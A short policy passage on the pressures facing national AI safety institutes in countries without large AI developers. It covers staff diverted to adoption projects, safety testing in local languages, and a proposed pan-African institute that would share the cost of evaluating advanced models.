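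An institute in a country without large developers faces less pressure to protect a national champion. But it can still come under pressure from a ministry that has bought a foreign system, or from ministers who hope a foreign company will build a data centre. Adoption work can also take up a larger share of a small institute's staff. If a ministry borrows five people for an adoption project, an institute with 30 staff loses a sixth of its workforce, perhaps including everyone who understands biological risks.

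Testing a model in local languages and conditions is safety work, so these countries' special needs are not by themselves a reason to promote adoption. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes a continent-wide institute that would study African contexts and priorities and obtain enough computing power to evaluate the most advanced models. African countries could share the cost of specialists that few of them could afford alone, but they would have to agree on whose languages, hospitals and power grids to prioritize in testing.
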